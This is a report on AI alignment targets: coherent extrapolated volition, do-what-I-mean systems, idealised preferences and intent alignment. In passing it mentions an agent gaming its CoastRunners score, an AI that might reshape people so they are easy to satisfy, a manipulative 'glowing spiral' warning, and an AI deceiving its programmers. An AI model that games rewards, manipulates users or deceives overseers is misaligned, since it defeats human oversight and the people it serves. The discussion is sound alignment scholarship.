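# Coherent extrapolated volition and do-what-I-mean goals: can an AI act on what people want rather than on what they ask for?

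## Requests, intentions, preferences and considered wishes

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act as people want. A person's request, the purpose behind it, and the opinion the same person would hold after learning more can require different actions, and a system has to act on one of them. Under "do what I mean" (DWIM) proposals, the system acts on the purpose. Under proposals based on idealised preferences, of which coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best known, it acts on the opinion people would reach with more knowledge and more time to think.

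### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates the problem with a man named Fred, who faces two closed boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and guesses that it is in A, so he asks a friend to hand him A, but the friend knows that the diamond is in B.

The friend could tell Fred to ask for B, open both boxes so that he can look, hand him B, or quietly move the diamond into A. The friend could even let Fred make his mistake so that he learns to choose more carefully. A friend who means to help would not just hand him A and do nothing more. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of A his "decision", and the sense in which he still wants B his "volition".

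Why would it be wrong to hand over A? Yudkowsky gives four answers:

- Fred would be happier on opening B.
- Fred would look back on choosing A and wish he had chosen B, but not the other way round.
- Fred wanted the box with the diamond all along, and "box A" was only his guess at which one that was.
- Fred would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

All of these favour box B, but they can recommend different actions once the helper is powerful. A drug that left Fred delighted with an empty box would satisfy the test of happiness. An AI able to shape Fred's later opinions could satisfy the test of regret by making sure he never regretted anything. The appeal to what Fred wanted all along concerns Fred as he is now, while the appeal to what he would have chosen requires somebody to predict the choice of a better-informed Fred who does not exist.

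### Four things an AI could follow

Yudkowsky does not say why Fred wants a diamond, but suppose Fred plans to sell it and buy a fishing boat. His literal request is for box A, and his intention is to get the diamond. Behind that intention is a preference for having a boat, and a friend who knew this might skip the boxes and find him one. His considered wish is what he would want after learning more and reflecting. He might no longer want the boat if he learned that the fish in his bay were nearly gone, or if he realized that he wanted it only because his brother has one and did not count that as a reason.

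Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, makes nearly the same distinctions, using the labels "instructions", "expressed intentions", "revealed preferences" and "informed preferences". According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), AI researchers often conflate these targets. This causes problems because each target fails differently.

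Almost nobody argues that an AI should follow requests literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got his wish. Gabriel gives a modern example, an AI agent trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners. It went round in circles, collected a high score and never finished the race.

Acting on what a person intends fixes this kind of failure, but working out what a speaker has left unsaid takes a great deal of knowledge about language, customs and institutions. People can also intend harm, or base their intentions on mistakes. And as Gabriel points out, a system that works much faster than its operator will face choices about which the operator has formed no intention.

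Preferences are hard to identify. Economists often infer them from behaviour, assuming that people prefer whatever they choose, and call them "revealed preferences". Fred is a counterexample to the crude version of this view. An observer who records only that he reaches for A will conclude that he prefers A to B. To infer his preference correctly, the observer must also know what Fred believes about the boxes. A choice is also not good evidence that the person benefits. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a person who clicks on a link when doing so neither benefits him nor reflects anything he values. Gabriel adds that people choose things that harm them, that some of their preferences are for other people to suffer or to live differently, and that people adapt to deprivation by wanting less. An AI that served only those reduced wants would help to keep such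 people deprived.

The considered wish is attractive because it corrects for Fred's false belief. But nobody can observe what a better-informed Fred would choose, so the AI has to start from the actual Fred and apply some correction, which itself needs to be justified. Full information and sound reasoning may also correct less than one hopes. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that they are compatible with any aim, including a cruel or self-destructive one.

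How much the correction changes the person also matters. Fred with one more fact about a box is still recognisably Fred. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and asks what this Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Answering requires imagining years of education, and today's Fred might not recognise the man he would become. Yudkowsky thinks that a helper should go no further than a friend would readily agree to, and should defer to Fred if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. The box example is persuasive partly because Fred would so readily accept the correction.

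### When preferences are coherent

To act on somebody's preferences or considered wishes, an AI needs there to be something definite to act on. Decision theorists put this as a demand for coherence: a person's preferences should not contradict one another, so that one consistent ranking of outcomes could represent them. (In the name "coherent extrapolated volition" the word means something else, namely agreement between different people. Yudkowsky's word for contradiction within one person is "muddle", as with someone who would not want a banana if he got one and would complain if he didn't.)

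Transitivity is the best-studied part of coherence. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C. Their ranking should also stay the same over time unless something relevant changes, and it should not depend on how the options are described. A patient fails this last test if they accept an operation when told that 90 in 100 people survive it, but refuse the same operation when told that it kills 10 in 100.

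These failures are not equally serious. Someone who liked sweets at six and dislikes them at forty has not contradicted himself, though the change is a problem for an AI that has to plan for both ages. Sensitivity to wording is more serious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports a view that people construct their overall preferences when asked, influenced by the context and phrasing. If that is right, in some cases no ranking existed before the question.

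Failures of transitivity are the easiest to examine exactly. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an academic in 1955 who has three possible contracts:

- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

A man prefers job A to job B because the title is better and the pay only slightly lower. He prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because the difference in pay is now large. Each comparison is sensible on its own, but together they form a cycle.

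The academic starts with contract A. The dean offers him C for $20 under the table, and he pays because he prefers C. He then pays another $20 to swap C for B, and $20 more to swap B for A. This cycle is called a money pump. It leaves him with his original contract and $60 poorer, and nothing in his preferences prevents the dean from repeating it.

An obvious reply is that he can reason backwards if he knows all three offers in advance. He would pay to get A back at the last step, so accepting the second swap means ending up with A minus some money. He prefers C to that, so he takes the first swap and refuses the second, which stops the pump and leaves him with C.

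Gustafsson accepts this reply but constructs a money pump that avoids it. The dean first offers to end the matter for a small fee, with the academic keeping A. If the academic declines, the dean will offer him B for free, and if he declines that too, C for free. If he refuses all three offers, he keeps A without paying. The academic again reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take C over A, so at the second offer he is choosing between B and C, and he would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A minus the fee and B, and he prefers A minus the fee. His foresight leads him to pay to keep what he already had.

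Philosophers dispute whether this shows that cyclic preferences are irrational, partly because the argument assumes that the chooser would always pay some sum for a swap he favours. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, deny more broadly that rational agents must have preferences that fit into one overall ranking. But an AI that wants to help the academic has a simpler problem, even if no dean ever exploits him.

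None of the three contracts is best for him, because he prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. A rule that permits an option only if he prefers no other available option therefore permits none of them. Gustafsson considers a looser rule that can handle cycles, but it permits all three contracts, so it doesn't narrow the choice either.

The same thing shows up in the arithmetic. AI researchers commonly represent what a person is after with a reward function or utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that a system can look for the outcome with the highest one. For the academic the numbers would have to satisfy

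u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)

and no numbers do. A programmer can still force a ranking onto his choices by treating one of them as a slip. The system will then have something to maximise, but the ranking will owe as much to the programmer's decision about which choice was the slip as to the academic.

An AI can help a person who has not ranked everything. It needs a best option, or a few acceptable ones, among those available. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best does not need to rank the other four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a person who cannot say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and few decisions will ever depend on the answer. A person with gaps in her ranking often still has a best option or a few acceptable ones, but she does not if her preferences among the top options form a cycle.

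### Wanting to want

A person with conflicting desires sometimes wants one of them to win. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt illustrated this in 1971 with a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain from taking it, but he has a further desire that the wish to refrain be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. The addict fights the craving and loses every time, and he can meaningfully say that it moves him against his will.

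Frankfurt compared him with two other addicts. One has the same craving, and perhaps the same reluctance to take the drug, but has never cared which desire he acts on. The other is delighted with his addiction and would renew it if it faded. If all three took the drug equally often, an observer who learned their preferences only from their choices would help them all in the same way, although helping the first man seems clearly different from helping the last.

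An AI that knows a person's second-order desires therefore knows which of his wants he thinks should count, which a record of his choices doesn't show. Yudkowsky relies on this when he includes the people we wish we were among the things to extrapolate. But Frankfurt allowed that people can be ambivalent or self-deceived about their second-order desires, just as they can about ordinary ones, and that a conflict between second-order desires can leave a person with no settled view of which desire should move him.

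### Three positions

Most of the argument over what an AI should act on takes place between three positions.

- **Do what is meant.** The AI should carry out the intention behind an instruction, using what Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* describes as an explicit model of what the user wants or believes.
- **Do what people would want on reflection.** The AI should act on the wishes people would have if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better.
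- **Do not aim at preferences.** The AI should meet standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in those standards to negotiate and agree on them.

Choosing between them depends on questions that are partly empirical:

1. Are people's larger goals, the aims they hold for months or years and use to judge smaller choices, more coherent than their momentary preferences? If the academic above all wants to pay off a house, that goal may break his cycle. If his larger goals go in circles too, there is less to look for behind the request.
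2. Can an observer infer what people want from inconsistent behaviour, given that three different addicts can behave alike?
3. Does idealising a person lead to one answer, or does the answer depend on what he learns first and who teaches him? And if the real person rejects the result, does it have any claim on him?
4. Do different people's considered wishes agree? CEV would have an AI act only where they do, so widespread disagreement would leave it with little to do.
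5. Will a system that understands a wish act on it? A machine could know that Fred wants the diamond, and that the diamond is in B, and still hand him A or keep the diamond.

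## Coherent extrapolated volition: acting on what humanity would want

In May 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed a goal for a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. The AI would act on the wishes humanity would have after learning more and growing wiser, so far as those wishes agree. He assumed that its programmers had already solved what he considered the hardest problem, giving such a machine a lasting goal without automatically killing everyone. He thought people found the question of what the AI would end up doing far too entertaining, and he charged members of a mailing list $10 for 48 hours of arguing about it.

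### The formula

Yudkowsky states the proposal in one long sentence, which he calls poetic, and then explains it clause by clause. In one clause, CEV is what we would wish for if we *knew more*, which covers errors of fact such as Fred's guess about the diamond. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement that he edited with others, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you think she would want it if she could see the shelf.

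*Thought faster* covers cases where someone wants a bad solution because he hasn't thought about the problem for long enough. For example, he might want to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought he would see, and prefer, a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to include thinking better as well as faster.

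The phrase *were more the people we wished we were* brings in second-order desires. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An AI able to inspect Fred's mind finds that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that he made up the reason he gives. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that Fred will stop believing in celestial beings, but that his wish to be free of hatred will remain and grow stronger. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

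Coherent extrapolated volition includes the phrase *had grown up farther together* because people change their minds by dealing with one another. The AI should predict how people would develop under the social influences that make them kinder, rather than how each person would develop in isolation. It may leave out other influences, such as the most appealing trash television.

Two further clauses limit the AI to acting on the results only *where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges* and *where our wishes cohere rather than interfere*. Convergence is about the future. If humanity could still go either way on some matter, the AI should wait and leave both ways open. Coherence is about whether different people's wishes add up or cancel out.

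Finally, the AI should extrapolate our wishes *as we wish that extrapolated* and interpret them *as we wish that interpreted*. Before working out what Fred wants, it has to work out which of his desires he would want it to consider. If people would prefer a different procedure altogether, it should switch to that one.

This could easily become circular, because asking what Fred would call wise if he were wiser already requires a definition of wisdom. Yudkowsky avoids this by working in steps. The AI works out what Fred would count as wisdom if he knew more and thought faster. Then it works out what a Fred who was wiser by that definition would count as wisdom, and so on, keeping track of how far it has moved from the original Fred.

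Yudkowsky imagined the AI modeling each person's mind in detail, rather than polling people and extending the trend. It would use the model to predict what you would think if you had new knowledge, spent a year thinking, and grew up for another fifty years. One worry is that a model detailed enough to do this might itself be a person. He accepted that avoiding this could limit how well the AI predicts individuals, but hoped it could still predict large groups. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to a proposal without being able to predict much about any one of them.

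In Arbital's shorter formula, the AI should do what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better, to the extent that most of them would want the same things. This version omits growing up together and requires people to know everything the AI knows, rather than just "more". A person who knew that much would be very different from Fred with one extra fact about a box.

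### Spread, muddle and distance

How far should the AI trust an extrapolation? Yudkowsky offers three measures, which he calls ad hoc and expected to replace.

- *Spread* is unpredictability. The AI may be able to predict that you will want a banana tomorrow, or that you won't, or only that there is a 30% chance.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Suppose Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant on finding box A empty. There is no clear sense in which he wants either box.
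- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At short distance he would readily agree. At medium distance he would need a long education, after which the result would seem obvious. At long distance he would find it incomprehensible. His actual decision is at distance zero.

Fred's wish not to murder Steve is at medium distance. Reducing one of these quantities can increase another. Someone who cannot choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City has a spread-out volition. If a nicer version of him would predictably move to Australia, extrapolating to that version removes the spread but adds distance. Extrapolation can also add spread, because a person who has not settled what kind of person to become has also left hundreds of later decisions open.

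### How wishes add up

Yudkowsky would give a wish more weight the more people share it, the more strongly they feel it, and the better they have thought it through. He would give it less weight as more people oppose it, though muddled opposition would count for less. Unlike in a simple majority vote, a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.

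He gives no formula, but an example invented for this report shows how this could work. In a group of 100 people, each side's weight is the number of people on it, multiplied by the strength of their wish and by a clarity score from 0 (completely muddled) to 1 (not muddled at all).

| Side | People | Strength | Clarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 60 | 1 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Against | 10 | 5 | 0.9 | 45 |
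| Indifferent | 30 | 0 | – | 0 |

The ten win, but if the sixty sorted out their muddle, their clarity would rise to 1 and they would win by 60 to 45, without any of them feeling more strongly. The result therefore depends heavily on how the AI measures strength and clarity, and there is no agreed scale for comparing one person's strength of feeling with another's.

Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier to stop something than to bring it about, because preventing one outcome leaves people all the other options, which steering them into a single outcome would take away. Predictions about distant selves are also unreliable. If there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow, he thinks that may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop them destroying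 the cheesecakes they have.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the predicted wish has a weight of 80 and the AI may act on any wish that weighs at least 40. Suppose also that long distance cuts the weight of "do this" to a tenth, but the weight of "don't do that" only to seven tenths. The case for promoting cheesecake then weighs 8 and the case for protecting it weighs 56, so the AI only protects it.

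### When there is no answer

If an AI cannot reach a confident answer, Yudkowsky would have it leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down. He accepts that humanity may not want anything in the required sense.

Arbital distinguishes partial from total failure to find coherent wishes. People may all want an AI not to turn them into paperclips and still disagree about pizza toppings, in which case the AI should prevent the first and not intervene in the second. But if a procedure finds no coherent wish even to avoid being turned into paperclips, the procedure is probably at fault, and the programmers should look for a better one. They cannot do this many times, because after a dozen attempts, the version that passes is probably the first one whose remaining flaws nobody can see.

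Pizza also serves for a case like that of the academic with his three contracts. Someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Arbital suggests several ways to help him:

- Give him what he would pick if he had to choose among all three at once.
- Give him what he would enjoy most.
- Let him choose for himself, and concentrate on making sure that nobody has poisoned the pizza.
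- Give him what he would ask for after learning that his preferences go in a circle, unless the answer depends on how one explains it to him.

These suggestions are sensible, but only the one about explaining the circle to him is meant to find his considered wish, and it comes with instructions to fall back on the others if it fails.

### An initial dynamic

Yudkowsky calls the procedure that turns knowledge about people into an interpretation of what they want a "dynamic". CEV is an *initial* dynamic, the one the programmers write. Its purpose is to find out what humanity would want to replace it with, which might be another AI, a legislature, a constitution, or something else that isn't an AI.

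He saw this clearly only after writing the essay. Two days later he added a passage calling the essay "already obsolete", because he had confused the initial procedure with a permanent arrangement, a "Nice Place to Live". A permanent arrangement might need a small set of background rules that ordinary people can learn and understand, but the initial procedure should contain as few such rules as possible, since each is a guess and some are hard to remove.

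His example of a rule that is hard to remove is compromise. If the AI needs broad agreement before it changes anything, it also needs broad agreement to drop that requirement. The programmers' first attempt could then last indefinitely if nobody could gather enough support to replace it. So he demoted his rules about coherence and influence, including the one that makes it easier to stop things than to do them, to optional parts of the initial procedure.

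The correction makes those rules less reassuring, because the strong veto might not apply to the choice of CEV's replacement, which would be the most consequential thing the AI ever did. Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete but did not abandon CEV. He left the old text in place to show that he was still working on it, and the later restatement defends the idea at length.

He starts with humanity as a whole, instead of having the AI give each individual their own wish, because of a similar concern about irreversible steps. A collective procedure could still result in giving everyone that independence. But separate individual procedures could not change the rules for how individuals affect one another, so the programmers would have to get those rules right on the first try. He admits that, under a collective procedure, an extrapolated majority could overrule a minority.

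In the June mailing-list post *Re: Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) also distinguished what extrapolated humanity would *want* from what it would *decide*. An AI with the fixed goal of satisfying people's wants could succeed by altering people until they were easy to satisfy. He proposed instead that the AI treat its decisions as approximations of those extrapolated humanity would make, so that it would alter people only if extrapolated humanity would decide to do so. This approach also suits people who aren't maximising anything, because they can decide that something is good enough. He did not know how to define it formally.

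### Whims and later horror

Yudkowsky says explicitly that "the whim of this present moment" still counts for something, but if a person's future self would predictably shriek in horror at it, the future self's preference may outweigh it despite the added distance. Larger goals have no special status in the formula. A ten-year ambition counts to the extent that it would survive more knowledge and more thought, and Fred's plan to buy a fishing boat might not.

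On this view, letting people vote directly is a bad idea only because their decisions don't match their volitions. Yudkowsky expects the mismatch to shrink as people grow wiser, until their votes could settle what their volition is.

This is more intrusive than Yudkowsky's advice to friends, who should stop once Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. He gives that advice because humans predict one another badly and are too inclined to interfere for other people's good. He doesn't think the same precautions suit a powerful machine. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, and Fred indignantly tells it to obey. If the genie then grants the wish and Fred dies, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between that and shooting him. A superintelligence might well predict better than a friend, but Fred can't check that its programmers kept the inclination to interfere out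 of it.

### Why ask humanity?

A simpler plan would be to give the AI a list of good principles. Yudkowsky objects that any such list leaves too much out. Suppose, as a simplification, that what people care about is a sum of many drives:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Ten well-chosen principles might capture the first ten terms. The AI would then disregard the other 235 terms wherever they conflicted with those ten. For example, it might keep everybody safe by taking away their liberty.

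A list also makes permanent the opinions of the people who wrote it. Arbital asks what the ancient Greeks, if they had invented superintelligence, could have told it to do without ruining the future from our point of view. Their own values might have led them to ask for glorious deaths in combat. Telling the AI to do "what is right" would not have given it anything to compute. Having it act on a prediction of what people will think in a thousand years would not work either, because the AI would influence what they think, and because by then they might have accidentally rewired their brains for permanent bliss. The Greeks would have needed a way to tell moral progress from other change without already knowing where progress leads. CEV counts a change of mind as progress if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

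CEV would have corrected the Greeks' love of glory in battle only if it came from mistakes about the world or themselves. Had it survived every fact and argument, CEV would have given them their glorious deaths. Yudkowsky thinks it more likely that the Greeks were mistaken, and that we are making similar mistakes today. He lists sending children to school among the ordinary practices that later generations might regard as crimes.

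Another motive is fairness. Yudkowsky thinks that the people who happen to program a superintelligence deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He tests the idea by asking what advice an outsider could give to al-Qaeda programmers who are competent, cautious and sincerely afraid of making a mistake. Neither he nor they would agree to adopt the other's values. But each side might accept advice to distrust its present opinions, extrapolate what it would think if it knew more, and include everybody, and Yudkowsky follows this advice himself.

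He also hoped to leave people with less reason to fight over the AI. Arbital compares these people to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither wants the AI to be given the other's figure or the average of the two, but they may agree to have it reason from evidence by the rules of probability, particularly before it has announced a result. The analogy is weaker for values, because the scientists agree that the electron has one mass. Arbital itself describes it as unlikely that all humans embody the same moral questions.

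A commenter on that page raises the more practical objection that giving everyone an equal say would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, whose cooperation the plan needs. Those who expect to lose most of their power have a reason to fight the plan even if its procedure is fair.

### The Last Judge

The programmers might make a mistake in the procedure itself, so perhaps somebody should look at the result before the AI acts on it. Yudkowsky suggests a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who sees the extrapolated outcome and answers only yes or no. Arbital adds that if the answer is no, the programmers should learn nothing else, and suggests that the judge, a volunteer, might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no.

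A good outcome can look dreadful. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He considers it guaranteed that something about a better future will horrify us. The Greeks face the same problem. If they look at the result, they will see a future without glorious deaths and be tempted to overrule it, but if they refuse on principle to look, they may miss a programming error that gets them turned into paperclips.

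Restricting the judge to yes or no keeps her from asking for a future she prefers. Yudkowsky writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." But programmers who try a new procedure after every refusal are also steering, so he would allow them only three tries. He says anyone who needs more is incompetent. Choosing among three outcomes gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, whereas choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits.

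A one-word answer also leaves out the judge's reasons. The judge from 1800 might refuse both a world of paperclips and a world with interracial marriage, and the programmers would not know whether the machine was faulty or the judge was prejudiced. Yudkowsky did not settle whether the plan needs a Last Judge at all. His general rule was to trust nothing until you have seen that it works better than you do.

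### Indirect normativity

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed CEV as a form of "indirect normativity", which means giving an AI a procedure for finding out what it should value instead of a list of values. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on how to direct an artificial superintelligence, opens its survey of earlier attempts with CEV and Bostrom's discussion of it.

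Bostrom considered two alternatives. Under the first, *moral rightness*, the AI does whatever is morally right and uses its superior intelligence to find out what that is. Nobody has to decide how far to extrapolate people's wishes, and the AI would still act well even if humanity's considered wishes turned out to be wicked. But the instruction makes sense only if moral questions have answers, and those answers might be bad for us. If the right thing were to create as much pleasure as possible, the AI might use the matter in human bodies to make something that feels more pleasure than we do.

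Under *moral permissibility*, the AI chooses the act that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer among those that are not morally wrong. As long as morality doesn't require the best act, the AI could keep a small part of the universe for humans even if converting everything into pleasure would be morally better.

Yudkowsky already had a reply to moral rightness in 2004. If some moral argument would persuade everybody who heard it with an open mind, extrapolated humanity would accept it, and CEV would follow it. Arbital goes further and identifies what a person means by "right" with that person's own extrapolated volition. Someone who believes moral facts don't depend on anybody's opinion will reject both replies, because on that view all of humanity could reflect perfectly and still be wrong.

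Requiring CEV to act only in morally permissible ways would add a limit that Yudkowsky refused to write in. When a correspondent worried that an extrapolated majority might override people's inalienable rights, he agreed that his procedure did not rule this out. He expected that if he wrote down ten such rights, he would get at least three wrong. Bostrom's version leaves it to the AI to find the limits, which avoids the programmers' mistakes. But it also brings back the problem the Greeks had with "right", because "permissible" needs a definition too.

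### Why not the first AI

In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote as though CEV would be the goal of the first superintelligence, which a careful team would launch before a careless team could build its own. In the later restatement, CEV is a goal for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target, and perhaps for their second AI rather than their first.

Arbital gives several reasons. CEV is an open-ended mission for an AI acting on its own, which is harder to make safe than a limited task. It is recursive, because the AI has to work out what procedure people would want it to use. Phrases such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" also depend on value judgements that programmers may not be able to write as code. They might first need an AI that understands what they mean by such phrases, and building that would require an AI that can learn goals from people, so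 CEV would depend on both working.

The page recommends that the first AI be a "Task AGI", a system that performs some relatively simple job that gets humanity out of immediate danger. Everyone would agree in advance to attempt CEV afterwards. The page allows an exception if CEV proves formally simpler than it seems and there is unusually long to prepare, but not if such AI is twenty years away or less. A limited task is plausibly easier to specify, though perhaps by less than one would hope, because what counts as a "harmful" side effect already depends on a good deal of what people value.

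In a signed note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky was more pessimistic. Thomas Cederborg had pointed out that one method of bargaining between extrapolated people could hand the whole future to a small minority who wanted everyone else to suffer. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, potentially including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV. He added that humans of present intelligence probably should not try it, even with a long time to deliberate. The flaw also weakens his 2004 argument that the programmers need not get the procedure exactly right because extrapolated humanity would correct it. Extrapolated humanity has to reach its decisions by some rule, and if the programmers get that rule wrong, it may put the wrong people in charge of the corrections.

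## Do what I mean: acting on the intention behind an instruction

The phrase "do what I mean" is more than thirty years older than CEV. It began with typing errors, when Warren Teitelman was building a system for writing programs in Lisp, a language popular with AI researchers. In *History of Interlisp*, he traces the idea to 1960, when a compiler rejected his program with the message that he had misspelled DIMENSION. He thought that if the compiler could detect the misspelling, it could have corrected the word and continued.

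Some years later he was working at a teletype whose keys stuck and doubled letters. Any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have known what he was trying to type, even without knowing what his program was for, so he saw no reason why a computer shouldn't. He called the result DWIM. (He dates it to 1970, but *Background and Acknowledgements*, the history in an old Interlisp manual, gives 1968.)

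Lisp normally stopped with an error when it reached an undefined name. With DWIM switched on, it first compared the name with a list of names that would make sense there, and scored how far each was from what the user had typed. Doubled and swapped letters counted as small differences because typists often make those mistakes. If the best match was close enough, DWIM made the correction, printed a message and carried on. Otherwise it offered the match to the user and waited. If the user didn't answer, it eventually chose yes or no, depending on how close the match was.

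DWIM was more cautious about changing a user's program than a command he had just typed. *Automated programmering* (Teitelman, 1972) describes a user who types DEFIN as a command, which DWIM immediately changes to DEFINE. If DWIM finds NN inside a program he has written, and N looks more likely, it asks him before changing anything. Users could undo every correction.

DWIM's corrections were fairly safe. According to the *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual, even a wrong correction did no harm, because the user would have had to step in to deal with the original error anyway. The only exception was a correction that started destroying information before the user could stop it, and the manual reports that this had not yet happened.

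Something very similar happened at the research centre Xerox PARC, according to a well-known story in the *DWIM* entry of the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the program that read users' typed commands. A colleague typed "delete *$" to clear out his old backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign, but there weren't any. DWIM reported that it couldn't find *$, treated the command as "delete *", and began deleting every file on the disk. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen. Teitelman's own history doesn't mention this, and the entry gives no date and names only him, so some details may be embellished.

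"Delete *$" and "delete *" differ by one character, so a spelling corrector treats them as a close match. But a user who types the first to delete his backups, and has none, wants nothing to be deleted. DWIM could measure how much two commands differed in spelling, but not how much their effects differed, and it had no representation of why a user deletes files. At the end of his 1972 paper, Teitelman called his system a first step and named "representing the intent behind a user request" as the problem to attack next.

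### Curing cancer, level by level

Yudkowsky's do-what-I-mean hierarchy, on Arbital, ranks AIs by how much they understand about the person giving the instruction. In his example, someone tells a Task AGI, the limited kind of AI he would build before attempting CEV, to cure a patient's cancer.

At the lowest level, the AI has no understanding of human intentions. It looks for ways to remove a patient's cancer, and some of these would kill the patient. Nothing in the system marks those plans as worse than the others, so the users have to review each plan and veto the bad ones. This protects the patient only from side effects that the users notice.

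The next level is *Do What You Don't Know I Dislike*. The AI now has a general idea of what people care about, including health. It proposes a plan that seals off the blood vessels it has to cut, because it expects users to prefer plans that leave the patient well. Users still check its plans, but they need fewer rounds of questions to reach one they can accept.

With *Do What You Know I Understood*, the AI also has a model of what its users believe. It can compare their expectations with its own and report the differences. Suppose a doctor approves a treatment thinking that the patient will keep her hearing, but the AI predicts that she will go deaf. Deafness may be worth accepting to save her life, but the doctor hasn't agreed to it, and the AI can tell him that it expects her to lose her hearing.

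*Do What I Know I Mean*, or DWIKIM, requires a psychological model of the user that can predict his behaviour and show what he wants. An AI at this level could read a lot of online writing, work out how people think, and guess that the doctor wants the cancer gone because he wants the patient to be healthier. It could then rule out bad plans that nobody thought to warn it about. It would also have known to do nothing about the missing backup files.

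At the *Do What I Don't Know I Mean* (DWIDKIM) level, the AI notices when knowing something more might change the user's mind, as when Fred asks for box A. The only level above this is extrapolated volition.

### Why warn the user?

Fred's friend might reasonably just hand him box B. Yudkowsky recommends that an AI at the DWIDKIM level instead warn the user and leave the instruction as it is until the user changes it, unless the AI's designers trust its model of the user a lot.

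One reason is that people can confirm the purposes they already have. If the AI asks the doctor whether he wants the patient to survive, he can answer. But suppose the AI predicts that he would call off the treatment if he read a certain study. He can't confirm that by introspection, because he hasn't read the study. The obvious way to find out is to show it to him. If the AI was right, he changes his mind a few minutes later, and if it was wrong, he goes ahead and the AI learns something about him. If the AI quietly cancels the treatment instead, he doesn't get to see the study or make the decision himself.

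Yudkowsky also urges caution for an engineering reason, because an AI that makes its own plans using a detailed model of what people want has a very complicated goal, which is harder to train and more likely to break. He thinks the danger may be smaller if the model only flags problems in plans made by a simpler system. A false alarm wastes somebody's time, which is less harmful than a mistaken plan that can kill the patient.

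Warning the user can itself put him in danger. In one Arbital example, the AI tells the user that a far more intelligent version of him would want him to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes, because it might change his mind about some things. It then asks whether he would like to check if he finds that argument valid. An accurate model of human psychology would also make it easier for the AI to deceive its programmers if something else went wrong with it.

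Sometimes a warning is unnecessary. The friend who brings lemonade instead of orange juice doesn't need to ask first, because if she has guessed wrong she only has to walk back to the kitchen. How far an AI should go on its own therefore depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### The case for stopping at intention

Why go any further up the hierarchy than what the user means? Several researchers would rather not, at least to begin with.

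Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he used the more specific term "intent alignment". He compares the AI to a human assistant who is trying his best to help H. The assistant thinks H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano still considers the assistant aligned because he was trying to get H what H wanted, even though he was wrong about the fruit. Learning more about H would make him better at his job without making him more aligned.

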